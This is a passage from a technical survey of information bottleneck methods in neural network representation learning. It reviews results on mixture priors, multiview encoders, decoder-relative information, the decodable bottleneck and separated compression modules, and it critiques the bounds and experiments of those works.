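The 2025 experiments used two encoders. CNN4 has four convolutional layers, with 8 or 16 filters each, followed by two linear layers. ResNet18 is a standard 18-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet. The decoder was a single linear layer, so that it would add little regularization. Each class had 20 centres, and training lasted 200 passes through the data. INTEL has about 24,000 landscape photographs in six classes, and USPS has 9,298 handwritten digits. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

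| Encoder and dataset | No penalty | VIB | Category-dependent VIB | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN4, CIFAR-10 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| CNN4, USPS | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
| CNN4, INTEL | 75.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 49.7 |

The four methods rank in the same order in every row. The mixture gained between 1.1 and 5.5 percentage points over VIB, while VIB gained at most 1.4 points over no penalty. Sefidgaran and colleagues expected smaller effects on ResNet18, because its earlier training had already included regularization and data augmentation. On CIFAR-100, however, the mixture's gain over VIB was 3.9 points, the second largest in the table.

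The CIFAR-100 result is also surprising because the penalty helped even though the centres were rough estimates. A batch of 128 images contains, on average, only 1.3 images from each of the 100 classes, and these are used to update 20 centres. With η₁ = 0.01, the moving average draws on roughly the last hundred batches, or about 130 images per class.

The table reports the best average test accuracy over all the penalty weights tried. Choosing the weight on the test set somewhat inflates every penalized result. This probably does not explain the mixture's lead, since the other penalties had the same advantage, but it makes gains of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret.

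The low baselines are a more serious limitation. Ordinary residual networks passed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the mid-2010s, while the best ResNet18 here reached 84.8%. A network that overfits badly is easier to improve with a new penalty. The comparison also omits common remedies such as weight decay, dropout and stronger data augmentation, which might produce the same gains or make the penalty redundant. It doesn't include a simple penalty on the distance to a class centre either, which would show how much of the gain comes from clustering alone. The experiments also don't include large models or large datasets.

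Test accuracy is also only indirect evidence for the theory. The table does not show whether the mixture reduced the generalization gap or lowered the training error, and it does not compare the description lengths of the trained encoders.

### Several encoders with different views

Some systems divide the input among several encoders. For example, each camera in a group may encode its own picture and send the representation to a central decoder. The encoders cannot communicate, so each must compute its representation without access to what the others send. *Multiview Representation Learning via Distributed Joint Latent Space Structuring* (Sefidgaran, Krasnowski and Zaidi, 2026) extended the mixture to this case.

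The simplest extension gives each view its own mixture and adds up the penalties, but this counts shared information once per encoder. Suppose a class has two equally common, well-separated clusters, and two encoders always choose the same one. Separate mixtures give a penalty of log 2 per encoder, or 1.39 nats in total, whereas a joint description counts the cluster only once, for a penalty of 0.69 nats.

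The joint prior is a mixture of products. Each component selects one centre per view, and a single weight applies to the whole combination. In the example, only the two matching combinations have positive weight. Training divides the work as follows:

1. Each encoder sends the server the relative entropies between its representations and its own centres.
2. The server computes the responsibilities of the combinations, updates their weights and calculates the penalty and the gradients.
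3. Each encoder receives its gradients and its share of the weights, and updates its own network and centres.

With 20 centres per view, there are 400 combinations for two views, 160,000 for four and 25.6 billion for eight, so a system with many views needs far fewer centres per view.

Sefidgaran and colleagues support the joint prior with a bound that sums the description lengths of the separate views and subtracts a term for their joint distribution. Correlation between the representations increases this term and so lowers the bound. They conclude that encoders may benefit from sending redundant information, contrary to the intuition that each should send something different. However, the bound covers only the generalization error. If all the encoders send the same information, they may omit a detail that appears in only one view, which would raise the empirical risk.

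The theorem is also false as stated, because the memorizing encoder is a counterexample. With one view, a billion possible inputs and 10,000 training examples, the theorem's description length is about 1.3 nats and its bound about 0.03, but the generalization error is close to 0.5. The proof requires only that the prior stay the same when all matched training and ghost representations are swapped at once. But it relies on a 2023 argument that swaps each pair independently at random, so the prior must stay the same under every combination of swaps. Averaging over all these combinations would repair the proof and keep the subtracted term. The argument for redundancy therefore still holds, but with a larger description length.

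They also prove a bound for regression. If the squared distance between any two targets is at most R, the expected generalization error is at most

R√(8 MDL(Q)/n) + R√(2/n).

The prior must now be symmetric under all rearrangements of the examples, not just those among examples with the same label. In practice, all examples share one mixture, so the penalty also applies to information about the target.

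In some experiments, each encoder received a differently distorted copy of the same image. Light distortion erased 5% of the pixels and slightly rotated and rescaled the image. Heavy distortion erased 20% and also shifted the image by up to a fifth of its size. In other experiments, each encoder received only part of the image. The table shows some of the results, in percent correct.

| Views and dataset | Distortion | VIB for each view | Joint mixture |
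|---|---|---|---|
| 2, CIFAR-10 | Light | 63.9 | 67.5 |
| 2, CIFAR-10 | Left and right parts | 61.0 | 65.2 |
| 2, CIFAR-100 | Light | 44.1 | 46.8 |
| 2, USPS | Light | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| 2, USPS | Left and right parts, heavy | 51.5 | 62.7 |
| 4, CIFAR-10 | Left, right, upper and lower parts | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| 4, USPS | Heavy | 58.8 | 69.6 |
| 8, CIFAR-10 | Heavy | 44.7 | 52.9 |

The joint mixture did best in all 21 classification comparisons, by 0.4 to 11.2 points. The gains were largest under heavy distortion, where each view alone is unreliable. The improvement was small in four tests of predicting age from face photographs, with squared error falling from 0.486 to 0.478 in the best case and from 0.604 to 0.602 in the worst. The shared mixture may be part of the reason, since it penalizes useful information about age along with the rest.

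These results do not show how much the joint prior itself helps, because they include no comparison with a separate mixture for each view. Much of the gain may come from the class-dependent centres, which already outperform VIB when there is only one encoder. The views are also distorted copies of one image, so they overlap heavily, which favors a method that tolerates redundancy. Views from different kinds of sensors, such as a camera and a microphone, would be a harder test.

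## The view that a good representation depends on the decoder that will read it

The mixture prior encourages representations to cluster around a few centers, which makes them easy for a single linear layer to classify. The mutual information terms do not encourage this, because any one-to-one relabeling of U leaves both I(X;U) and I(U;Y) unchanged. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, concluded that the bottleneck objective does not distinguish representations that suit a simple decoder from those that do not.

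### Equal information, unequal usefulness

In the four-value example without label noise, x₁ and x₂ always have label 1, and x₃ and x₄ always have label 0. One encoder places x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on a line. A second encoder uses the same positions but in the order x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂. Both keep all four inputs distinct, so both have I(X;U) = 2 bits and I(U;Y) = 1 bit, and therefore the same bottleneck objective at every λ. A linear decoder, which can only set a threshold on the line, classifies the first representation perfectly. It misclassifies at least one of the four inputs in the second, because the two inputs labeled 1 lie at opposite ends.

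Amjad and Geiger give an example with four separate, equally likely regions of inputs that alternate between two classes. They compare two networks whose outputs U have the same I(X;U) and I(U;Y). Thresholding at 0.5 recovers the class exactly from one network's output but gives no information about the class from the other's.

They want a representation to be informative about the label, compressed, simple to classify from, and robust to small changes in the input. The bottleneck objective addresses only the first two properties. One of their remedies is to choose a decision rule, such as a threshold at 0.5, and measure information after applying it. This favors the better network in their example, but the compression term then has little effect because the rule's output has only two values. The remedy doesn't produce robustness either. Two networks that agree on every clean input still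 get the same score, even if a little noise would change the answers of only one of them.

On this view, VIB works because it departs from the bottleneck objective. Its noise makes nearby representations hard to tell apart, and its penalty depends on their positions. Amjad and Geiger argue that the reported successes of such methods "cannot be attributed" to the original objective. Alemi and colleagues found robustness when λ was close to zero, which fits this explanation but does not show that the compression penalty contributes nothing.

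### Information for a restricted family of decoders

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the decoder into the definition of information. Let V be a family of decoders, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size, and let f(y|u) be the probability that a decoder f gives to label y. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest expected loss that any member can approach:

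H_V(Y|U) = inf over f in V of E[−log f(Y|U)].

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that receive no input, and the predictor-relative information is the difference:

I_V(U→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|U).

The definition requires that a decoder can always ignore its input, which guarantees that I_V(U→Y) is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, I_V(U→Y) equals I(U;Y). If V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a suitable fixed size, I_V(U→Y) equals the variance that a linear regression explains.

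The table applies the definition to the two encoders and gives the results in bits. A logistic decoder gives label 1 a probability that rises or falls steadily along the line. The last row is for logistic decoders that receive u² instead of u.

| | Order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Order x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;U) | 2 | 2 |
| I(U;Y) | 1 | 1 |
| I_V(U→Y), logistic in u | 1 | 0 |
| I_V(U→Y), logistic in u² | 0 | 1 |

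The third row has a zero because the second encoder's labels are symmetric about the origin, which makes the best logistic curve flat. Squaring u brings the two ends together, which helps the second representation and ruins the first, so which encoder is better depends on the decoder.

Predictor-relative information also violates the data processing inequality. For an ordinary logistic decoder, replacing u with u² raises the second encoder's information from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information about its subject as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They see the violation as an advantage because it explains why computing features from an image can help a classifier even though the computation adds no mutual information.

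A restricted family also makes estimation easier. Their general bound on the error depends on the complexity of V rather than on the number of values U can take. For linear regression with inputs, targets and weights of length at most 1, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.35 nats with 10,000 examples and 0.1 nats with about 120,000, regardless of how many coordinates the input has. The bound of Shamir and colleagues is 0.1 nats only with about 3 million examples for a representation with just two values, though it covers unrestricted decoders.

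Recent papers use this measure to evaluate data and representations. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compares descriptions of raters by how much each one helps a model predict their ratings. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) measures what text adds to a forecast based on past values by the increase in the share of variance that a linear model explains. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the idea to compare representations. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single examples, which is negative when a model would do better without the input.

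The measure describes the best decoder in the family, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems with the same 1 bit of predictor-relative information. One is always right, and the other is wrong half the time. A high I_V(U→Y) therefore means that a good decoder exists, but training on a finite sample may find a bad one.

### The decodable information bottleneck

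Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, also tried to rule out the bad decoders. In their setting, one person trains an encoder for a known family of decoders V, and another then picks any decoder in V that minimizes the empirical risk. The encoder should be good enough that every such decoder does well on new data.

A representation U is V-sufficient if it maximizes I_V(U→Y). Equivalently, some decoder in V that reads U achieves the lowest population risk that any encoder would allow.

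The second requirement, V-minimality, concerns inputs that share a label. Take all the inputs with label y and give them new labels N in some arbitrary way, for example by calling half of the cats "0" and the other half "1". The information I_V(U→N), computed within that class, measures how well a decoder in V can predict the new labels. Averaging over all such relabelings and over all classes gives a quantity M_V(U), and the objective is to

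maximize I_V(U→Y) − λ M_V(U).

One of those relabelings marks which inputs were in the training set. A decoder that is right on the training examples of a class but wrong on other inputs of that class must treat the two groups differently, so it carries information about this relabeling. If no decoder in V can predict any relabeling better than chance, no decoder in V can overfit in this way.

Minimality allows the representation to hold information that the decoder cannot use. Suppose U has two coordinates, the correct label and a serial number unique to each input. I(X;U) is then maximal. But if the decoders in V use only the first coordinate, M_V(U) is zero and the representation is ideal for them. When V contains all decoders, M_V(U) is zero only if I(X;U|Y) is zero, which is the requirement behind Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck.

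### The theorem and what it assumes

Dubois and colleagues prove that if U is V-sufficient and V-minimal, every decoder in V that minimizes the empirical risk also has the lowest achievable population risk. This holds for any training set with at least one example of each label. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a decoder f has zero training loss but a positive population risk. For some label y, it then gives y a probability below 1 on some unseen inputs of that class.
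2. Relabel the inputs of class y, with 1 for those in the training set and 0 for the rest.
3. Adjust f to make a predictor of the new labels. Wherever f was certain of y, the new predictor states the overall frequencies of 1 and 0. Elsewhere it gives 0 a higher probability than its frequency.
4. All the training inputs fall where f was certain, so the new predictor loses nothing on them compared with always stating the frequencies. It gains on the unseen inputs where f was not certain. The relabeling is therefore partly predictable, and U is not V-minimal.

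Step 3 works only if the family allows such adjustments. A neural network can make them by changing the biases of its last layer. The theorem also assumes the logarithmic loss, finitely many inputs and representations, and labels determined by the input.

The theorem as stated fails without the assumption about labels, although Dubois and colleagues believe the assumption is unnecessary. In the noisy four-value example, the encoder that merges the equal pairs is sufficient and minimal for unrestricted decoders. All six training labels at the value b are 0, so the decoder with the lowest training loss gives label 1 zero probability there. On new data, 10% of the labels at b are 1, so the expected logarithmic loss is infinite.

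Sufficiency is also a strong premise. When the input determines the label, an unrestricted encoder can do all the classification, so the lowest achievable risk is zero. The theorem therefore assumes an encoder that already separates the classes perfectly on unseen inputs. It shows that no later choice of decoder can spoil this, but it doesn't show that training on a finite sample produces such an encoder.

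Dubois and colleagues leave open what happens when M_V(U) is small but not zero. The earlier memorizing encoder, with its million inputs and 10,000 training examples, suggests that the average over relabelings does not by itself determine the generalization error. A threshold decoder can identify exactly which inputs labeled 1 were in the training set. But that is one relabeling among about 2^500,000, and nearly all the others are almost unpredictable, so M_V(U) is less than a millionth of a bit even though the generalization error is 49.5 percentage points.

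### Training against arbitrary labels

Nobody can average over so many relabelings, so the practical method uses a few. For CIFAR-10, Dubois and colleagues number the images within each class and treat the four digits of that number as four arbitrary labels. Cat number 627 has the labels 0, 6, 2 and 7. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run a batch through the encoder and rescale the representations to mean 0 and variance 1.
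2. Train one decoder on the real labels, adjusting the encoder to help it.
3. Train four more decoders of the same design, one for each digit.
4. Adjust the encoder to raise the loss of these four decoders, with weight λ.

The last two steps work against each other, so training isn't guaranteed to converge. Without the rescaling, the encoder's outputs kept growing and changing faster than the extra decoders could adapt, which made the representation look minimal when it was not. Dubois and colleagues also gave those decoders five updates per batch and a learning rate 50 times as high. Updating everything once per batch needs less compute, but gave a test loss of 1.65 at its best λ, compared with 1.56 for five updates.

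They describe the objective as one that can be estimated with guarantees, but the guarantee covers only half of it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

2R + λ log|Y| + C √(2 log(1/δ) / n),

where R measures the complexity of V and C is the largest possible loss. The middle term does not shrink with more data. With ten classes and λ = 10, it is 23 nats. Since M_V(U) always lies between 0 and log|Y|, this term would be just as valid for a random guess at M_V(U). Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose and say that a tighter version is possible.

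The bound also treats the encoder as fixed, so it does not cover a trained one. Like Fischer's objective, the decodable bottleneck gives the memorizing encoder a perfect score on its own training set.

### The worst-case decoder and other experiments

A direct test of the theorem would cover every decoder that fits the training data. Dubois and colleagues instead searched for the worst one. They trained an encoder with about 21 million parameters on CIFAR-10, froze it, and trained a decoder to minimize the training loss minus 0.1 times the test loss. This decoder still fits the training set but does as badly as possible on the test set. The table gives its test loss and that of an ordinary decoder. A decoder that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30.

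| Training of the encoder | Worst decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Noise only | 8.61 | 4.34 |
| Weight decay | 10.25 | 4.96 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| VIB | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable bottleneck, matching decoders (128 hidden units) | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Decodable bottleneck, smaller decoders (2 units) | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Decodable bottleneck, larger decoders (8,192 units) | 1.94 | 1.74 |

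The decodable bottleneck did best in both columns, and its two losses differ by only 0.03. But VIB's differ by only 0.06, so a penalty that doesn't depend on the decoder family also protected against bad decoders. The decodable bottleneck's larger advantage is that it kept more usable information about the label. The results for both methods use the value of λ that did best on the test set.

As λ increased, the gap between training and test performance shrank steadily. Beyond λ = 10, further compression was not worthwhile because the representation lost too much information about the label. In another test, Dubois and colleagues overlaid each photograph with a random MNIST digit that was irrelevant to the label. A larger λ made it harder for a decoder to identify the digit.

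They also tested sufficiency separately, on CIFAR-100. They trained encoders for decoders of one width, then paired them with decoders of another, measuring performance on the training set to imitate a known distribution. Matching widths generally did best. An encoder trained for a 16-unit decoder was nearly useless to a one-unit decoder. But the differences mostly disappeared at widths of several hundred units, because encoders trained with such wide decoders produced classes that even a simple decoder could separate. The choice of decoder family may therefore matter less for sufficiency in large networks than the small examples suggest.

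In the last main experiment, Dubois and colleagues tested whether M_V(U) predicts the generalization gap of networks trained in the ordinary way. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, width, learning rate and other settings, and kept the 562 that reached a training loss of 0.01. They treated the early layers of each network as the encoder and the rest as the decoder. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

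| Measure | Gap in accuracy | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| M_V(U), matching decoders | 0.471 | 0.498 |
| M_V(U), larger decoders | 0.482 | 0.505 |
| Sharpness | 0.385 | 0.233 |
| Path norm | 0.347 | 0.357 |

A correlation of 0.471 means the measure ranks about 74% of pairs of networks correctly. Sharpness, which reflects how small a change to the weights raises the loss, reached 0.484 for accuracy in the earlier study that this experiment followed. The measure's lead over sharpness may therefore depend on the implementation. The larger decoders predicted the gap slightly better than the matching ones, which the theory does not explain.

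In a further comparison across two datasets and two architectures, M_V(U) had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap in loss when only weight decay varied, 0.62 when only learning rate varied, but only 0.09 when only dropout varied. These results support M_V(U) as a diagnostic more than as a training method. When Dubois and colleagues trained encoder and decoder together in the usual way, the decodable bottleneck roughly matched dropout on MNIST and did worse on the photographs with overlaid digits.

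### The disagreement with bounds for any decoder

The encoder-only bound of Sefidgaran and colleagues holds for every decoder, so it can be loose for a particular one. The representation with a label and a serial number never repeats a value, so an exact description takes the 16 nats per training example calculated earlier, and the bound is above 11. The bound is this high even though a decoder that uses only the label coordinate never makes a mistake, because it must also hold for a decoder that uses the serial numbers to memorize the training set.

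The approximate version of the theorem mostly avoids this problem, because the simplified encoder can drop the serial number if the decoder doesn't use it. But this requires knowing which coordinates the decoder uses.

The two sides disagree less about prediction than about whether the compression penalty should cover all the surplus information in U or only what the decoder can use. In practice, everyone trains the encoder with the loss of an actual decoder. Dubois and colleagues point out that the prediction term in VIB already corresponds to I_V(U→Y), though Alemi and colleagues, who introduced VIB, presented it as an approximation to I(U;Y). A scrambled representation therefore gives a linear decoder a high training loss, whatever the penalty.

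A bound that holds for every decoder is safer when the developer of an encoder does not know who will use it or how. Such a bound also applies to an encoder trained on a finite dataset, which the theorem for the decodable bottleneck does not cover unless the encoder is perfect. The decoder-relative approach makes sense when the decoder is simple and fixed in advance, because the encoder can then keep details that would otherwise count against it.

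In theory, a developer who is unsure of the decoder could choose a very large family of decoders, because a representation that is minimal for a large family is also minimal for every smaller family it contains. But in the worst-case test, training against decoders with 8,192 hidden units gave a loss of 1.94, compared with 1.41 for the matching family, and the results varied much more between runs.

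## The view that compression can be left to a separate module

Training with a compression penalty ties an encoder to one value of λ. This is inconvenient when λ reflects how limited communication is. A phone that sends image features to a server may switch between fast and slow connections, and ordinary VIB needs a separately trained encoder for each.

In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (October 2026), Tavakoli and Bose asked which part of the encoder has to change with λ. They split the encoder into a large network F and a small compressor. They train F to predict the labels with no compression penalty, then freeze it. The compressor turns F(X) into the noisy representation U, which a decoder takes as input. They retrain only the compressor and decoder for each λ.

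In the usual division, the encoder discards information and the decoder fits the labels. Under this view, most of the encoder only fits the labels, and a small module after it discards information.

### Fixed directions and adjustable gains

The idea comes from the one continuous case with a complete solution, in which the inputs X and targets Y are jointly Gaussian. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues solved it in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2005). The optimal encoder is linear with added Gaussian noise. It uses the directions found by canonical correlation analysis, a much older method that identifies the combinations of X and Y that correlate most strongly.

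Let sᵢ be the input's coordinate along direction i, scaled to variance 1, and let ρᵢ be its correlation with the matching combination of targets. The optimal representation has the coordinates

Uᵢ = αᵢsᵢ + noise of variance 1, where αᵢ² = max(0, ρᵢ² − λ) / (λ(1 − ρᵢ²)).

The directions do not depend on λ, which affects only the gains αᵢ. Direction i switches on when λ falls below ρᵢ². With correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the first direction switches on at λ = 0.81 and the second at λ = 0.25. The information is in nats:

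| λ | Gain, first direction | Gain, second direction | I(X;U) | I(U;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 3.43 | 0 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 6.11 | 1.41 | 2.37 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 20.5 | 5.66 | 4.77 | 0.96 |

The input contains 0.97 nats of information about the target in total. The number of active directions jumps, but each new gain starts from zero, so the encoder changes smoothly. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) gives geometric and information-theoretic accounts of these jumps. The same threshold rule applies to the four-value example, where the correlation between the pair and the label is 0.8 and the representation became informative at the square of that correlation, 0.64.

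### The sufficiency deficit

Images and class labels are not jointly Gaussian, so Tavakoli and Bose ask how much a frozen F can cost in general. Their measure is the sufficiency deficit,

ε = I(X;Y|F(X)) = I(X;Y) − I(F(X);Y),

the information about the label that F loses.

If the deficit is zero, separation does not worsen the optimum at any λ. Any encoder that reads X directly can be replaced with a compressor that reads F(X), picks a random input with that value of F(X), and outputs what the original encoder would have produced for it. I(U;Y) stays the same because F(X) contains all the information X has about the label. I(X;U) cannot rise because the compressor does not distinguish between inputs that share a value of F(X). In the four-value example, merging the equal pairs has zero deficit, so a compressor that receives only the pair can reach every optimal solution.

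In the Gaussian case, the deficit is 0.144 nats if F keeps only the first direction. This doesn't worsen the objective when λ is 0.25 or more, because the optimal encoder ignores the second direction anyway. The loss in the objective is 0.036 nats at λ = 0.1 and approaches 0.144 as λ goes to zero.

For K classes, Tavakoli and Bose prove that the loss at every λ is at most

Φ(ε) = τ log(K − 1) + h(τ), with τ = √(ε/2),

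where h is the entropy of a coin in nats. Once τ exceeds 1 − 1/K, the bound is simply log K. They also prove that for finitely many inputs the worst loss over all λ is at least ε. The gap between these limits is wide. With ten classes and a deficit of 0.01 nats, the upper bound is 0.41 nats.

### Three sources of decoder error

Even the best decoder of X has an expected logarithmic loss of H(Y|X). Tavakoli and Bose split whatever a real decoder g loses beyond that into three nonnegative terms:

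loss(g) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y|F(X)) + I(F(X);Y|U) + E[D(p(y|U)‖g(y|U))].

The terms are representation loss, compression loss and decoder mismatch. In the noisy four-value example, suppose F merges the equal pairs, the compressor reports the wrong pair 5.4% of the time, and the decoder still gives 90/10 odds as if the compressor made no errors. The representation loss is zero, the compression loss is about 0.12 bits and the mismatch is about 0.01 bits. The mismatch arises because the right odds depend on the compressor's noise, so the decoder has to change with λ too.

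Even with a sufficient F, a compressor of the wrong form can miss the optimum. Tavakoli and Bose show this with a source equivalent to the four-value example, in which F outputs +1 for one pair and −1 for the other. A compressor that adds Gaussian noise to this output is suboptimal at every λ below 0.64. Some noisy values make the pair almost certain and others leave it very uncertain, so the noise acts like a flip rate that varies from draw to draw. Any mixture of flip rates scores lower on the objective than the best single rate.

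### The image experiments

The study used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs of objects), with 5,000 training images from each, ten random seeds and eight values of λ from 0.005 to 0.5. The separated pipeline works as follows:

1. Train a small convolutional network and its classification layer on cross-entropy alone, then freeze both.
2. Run each training image through the network once and store the ten class probabilities.
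3. For each λ, train a new compressor that maps these probabilities to 32 noisy coordinates, together with a new decoder. The loss is cross-entropy plus λ times a VIB-style penalty, with a reference Gaussian fitted to the current representations.

The compressor therefore receives only the output of a trained classifier, never image features. The table compares this pipeline with VIBs trained from scratch at each λ and with a single VIB that receives λ as an extra input. Each dataset has its own models. Training operations and times are totals for all eight values of λ, and the other figures are averages over those values and the four datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

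| | Separated | One VIB per λ | One VIB with λ as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.6% | 57.3% | 60.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.171 | 1.181 | 1.123 |
| Cross-entropy + λ × penalty | 1.487 | 1.414 | 1.413 |
| Calibration error | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.070 |
| Training operations (10¹³) | 3.0 | 23.5 | 23.6 |
| Training time (seconds) | 141 | 293 | 489 |

Separation needed an estimated 7.7 times fewer operations than the individual VIBs but cut the time by only about half, because fitting many tiny networks is inefficient. It was more accurate than VIB on every dataset at every λ. When one model served all four datasets, separation was 67.1% accurate on the combined test set, compared with 57.1% for VIB.

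The advantage appears mainly at strong compression, as the CIFAR-10 results show. The last two columns give cross-entropy plus λ times the penalty, calculated from the reported averages.

| λ | Accuracy, separated | Accuracy, VIB | Cross-entropy, separated | Cross-entropy, VIB | Objective, separated | Objective, VIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 58.7% | 58.0% | 1.358 | 1.222 | 1.435 | 1.326 |
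| 0.036 | 57.1% | 54.2% | 1.445 | 1.306 | 1.664 | 1.538 |
| 0.134 | 53.0% | 41.9% | 1.540 | 1.556 | 1.948 | 1.879 |
| 0.259 | 46.2% | 26.7% | 1.645 | 1.809 | 2.145 | 2.091 |
| 0.5 | 29.1% | 10.3% | 1.935 | 2.304 | 2.300 | 2.304 |

At λ = 0.5, VIB's representation has collapsed and carries no information, so its predictions among ten classes are no better than chance. The learnability threshold of Wu and colleagues may explain why this happens well below λ = 1. They note that a network's limited capacity acts like additional uncertainty about the label, which lowers the λ at which learning stops.

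The collapse barely worsens VIB's objective, though. At λ = 0.5, the two methods' objectives are within about 0.005 nats of each other on all four datasets. The separated pipeline is far more accurate there, but its larger penalty nearly offsets that advantage in the objective. Someone who cares about accuracy will still prefer the separated pipeline, but it isn't a better solution to the problem both methods were given.

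At weak compression, VIB does better on most measures. At λ = 0.005, the separated pipeline was 1.6 percentage points more accurate on average, but its cross-entropy was 0.12 nats higher and its calibration error was roughly 0.1, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for VIB. The paper's abstract attributes the higher cross-entropy and calibration error to VIB, but its tables and conclusion show the opposite. Equal λ doesn't mean equal compression. When Tavakoli and Bose compared models with the same measured penalty, the two methods had nearly the same cross-entropy at penalties below about 2.5 nats, and VIB had lower cross-entropy at penalties above 3 nats.

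Their check on the deficit is weak. They subtract the test cross-entropy of a wider network, trained directly on the images, from that of the frozen one, and get at most 0.025 nats on any dataset. They acknowledge that this is a difference between two upper bounds and so does not bound the deficit. On CIFAR-10 both networks have a cross-entropy of about 1.19, but much better classifiers exist, so both probably miss much of the label information, and the true deficit could be many times the estimate.

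### Other ways to serve every λ

Flexible VIB needs no retraining when λ changes. *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, Ono and colleagues, 2024) replaces the logarithm of the decoder's probability with a second-order approximation around U = 0, which makes the VIB objective solvable. For K classes, the solution needs only K − 1 coordinates. A network h is trained with squared error to map each image to a fixed point for its class. For any λ between 0 and 1, the representation is then Gaussian with mean √(1 − λ) h(x) and variance λ in each coordinate, and the decoder's weights also have a closed form. As λ grows, this encoder shrinks the mean by the same factor in every direction, whereas the Gaussian bottleneck drops directions one at a time.

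The guarantee covers only the approximate objective. That objective caps the decoder's confidence, at 88% with two classes, so Kudo and colleagues rescale the outputs afterwards. Their method averaged 92.4% accuracy across five datasets, compared with 92.2% for VIB. It reached 92.35% at λ = 0, so compression contributed almost nothing to accuracy. Compression helped more with calibration, where the average error was 1.0% after tuning λ on validation data, compared with 1.7% for VIB. Tavakoli and Bose discuss flexible VIB, the most natural competitor to their own method, but did not include it in their experiments.

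Rate-conditioned networks instead let λ influence every layer. Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Rate VAE*, developed such a network for variational autoencoders, which compress an input in order to reconstruct it. The network multiplies each unit's output by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on log λ, and training draws a new λ at every step. They proved that, for a linear autoencoder, this form can exactly represent the optimal weights for every λ. Peng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-VIB*, applied the design to VIB and cut training time by about 80% compared with a search over separate models. Their separate VIBs also deteriorated quickly at large λ, while the shared network deteriorated less.

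Tavakoli and Bose's version uses a layer from *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) that scales and shifts each feature according to an extra input. This version is the strongest baseline in their study, and at λ = 0.5 it averaged 45% accuracy, close to the separated pipeline and well above the 28% of individual VIBs. Sharing one network across all values of λ therefore seems to prevent much of the collapse without freezing anything.

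Another baseline, from Binucci, Banelli and colleagues' *Opportunistic Information-Bottleneck for Goal-oriented Feature Extraction and Communication* (2024), applies the Gaussian solution directly. It treats the relation between the transformed input and the first layer of a pretrained network as Gaussian, and compresses the input accordingly. Tavakoli and Bose's reimplementation needed by far the fewest resources to train, but averaged only 42.7% accuracy.

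### A trade-off for a known distribution

Tavakoli and Bose's separation theorems describe the best trade-off when the distribution of inputs and labels is known, but they do not bound the generalization gap. Chechik and colleagues had drawn the same distinction in 2005. They did not regard I(X;U) as a regularizer, and pointed out that limiting it is useful even when the distribution is known exactly, because the aim is a compact representation.

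The memorizing encoder has zero deficit on its training set, so separation looks perfect there. But on the true source, with a million inputs and 10,000 training examples, it loses more than 99% of the information about the label. Training F on cross-entropy alone does not rule out such an encoder.

If the compressor and decoder learned from fresh examples, the frozen F would count as an encoder fixed in advance, and the simpler bounds for that case would apply to them. In the experiments, however, both stages used the same images. The frozen network's own classifier had a test cross-entropy of 0.116 on MNIST, but after the compressor and decoder were added it was 0.273, even at the weakest compression. This is probably because they learned from the network's outputs on images it had already fitted, where its predictions are more reliable than on new ones.

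## Whether ordinary networks compress their inputs during training

Tavakoli and Bose compress with a separate module, and VIB compresses with a penalty. Most networks have neither and are trained only to reduce the prediction loss. In 2017, researchers reported that such a network compresses its inputs anyway. If this were true in general, the bottleneck would help explain why deep learning works, as well as offering a way to regularize it. The dispute that followed was largely about what the researchers had measured.

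### The 2017 experiment

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained a small network on an artificial task. Each input was one of 4,096 equally likely 12-bit patterns, and the label had two possible values. The hidden layers had 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, all using the tanh function, which rises steadily through zero and flattens near −1 and 1.

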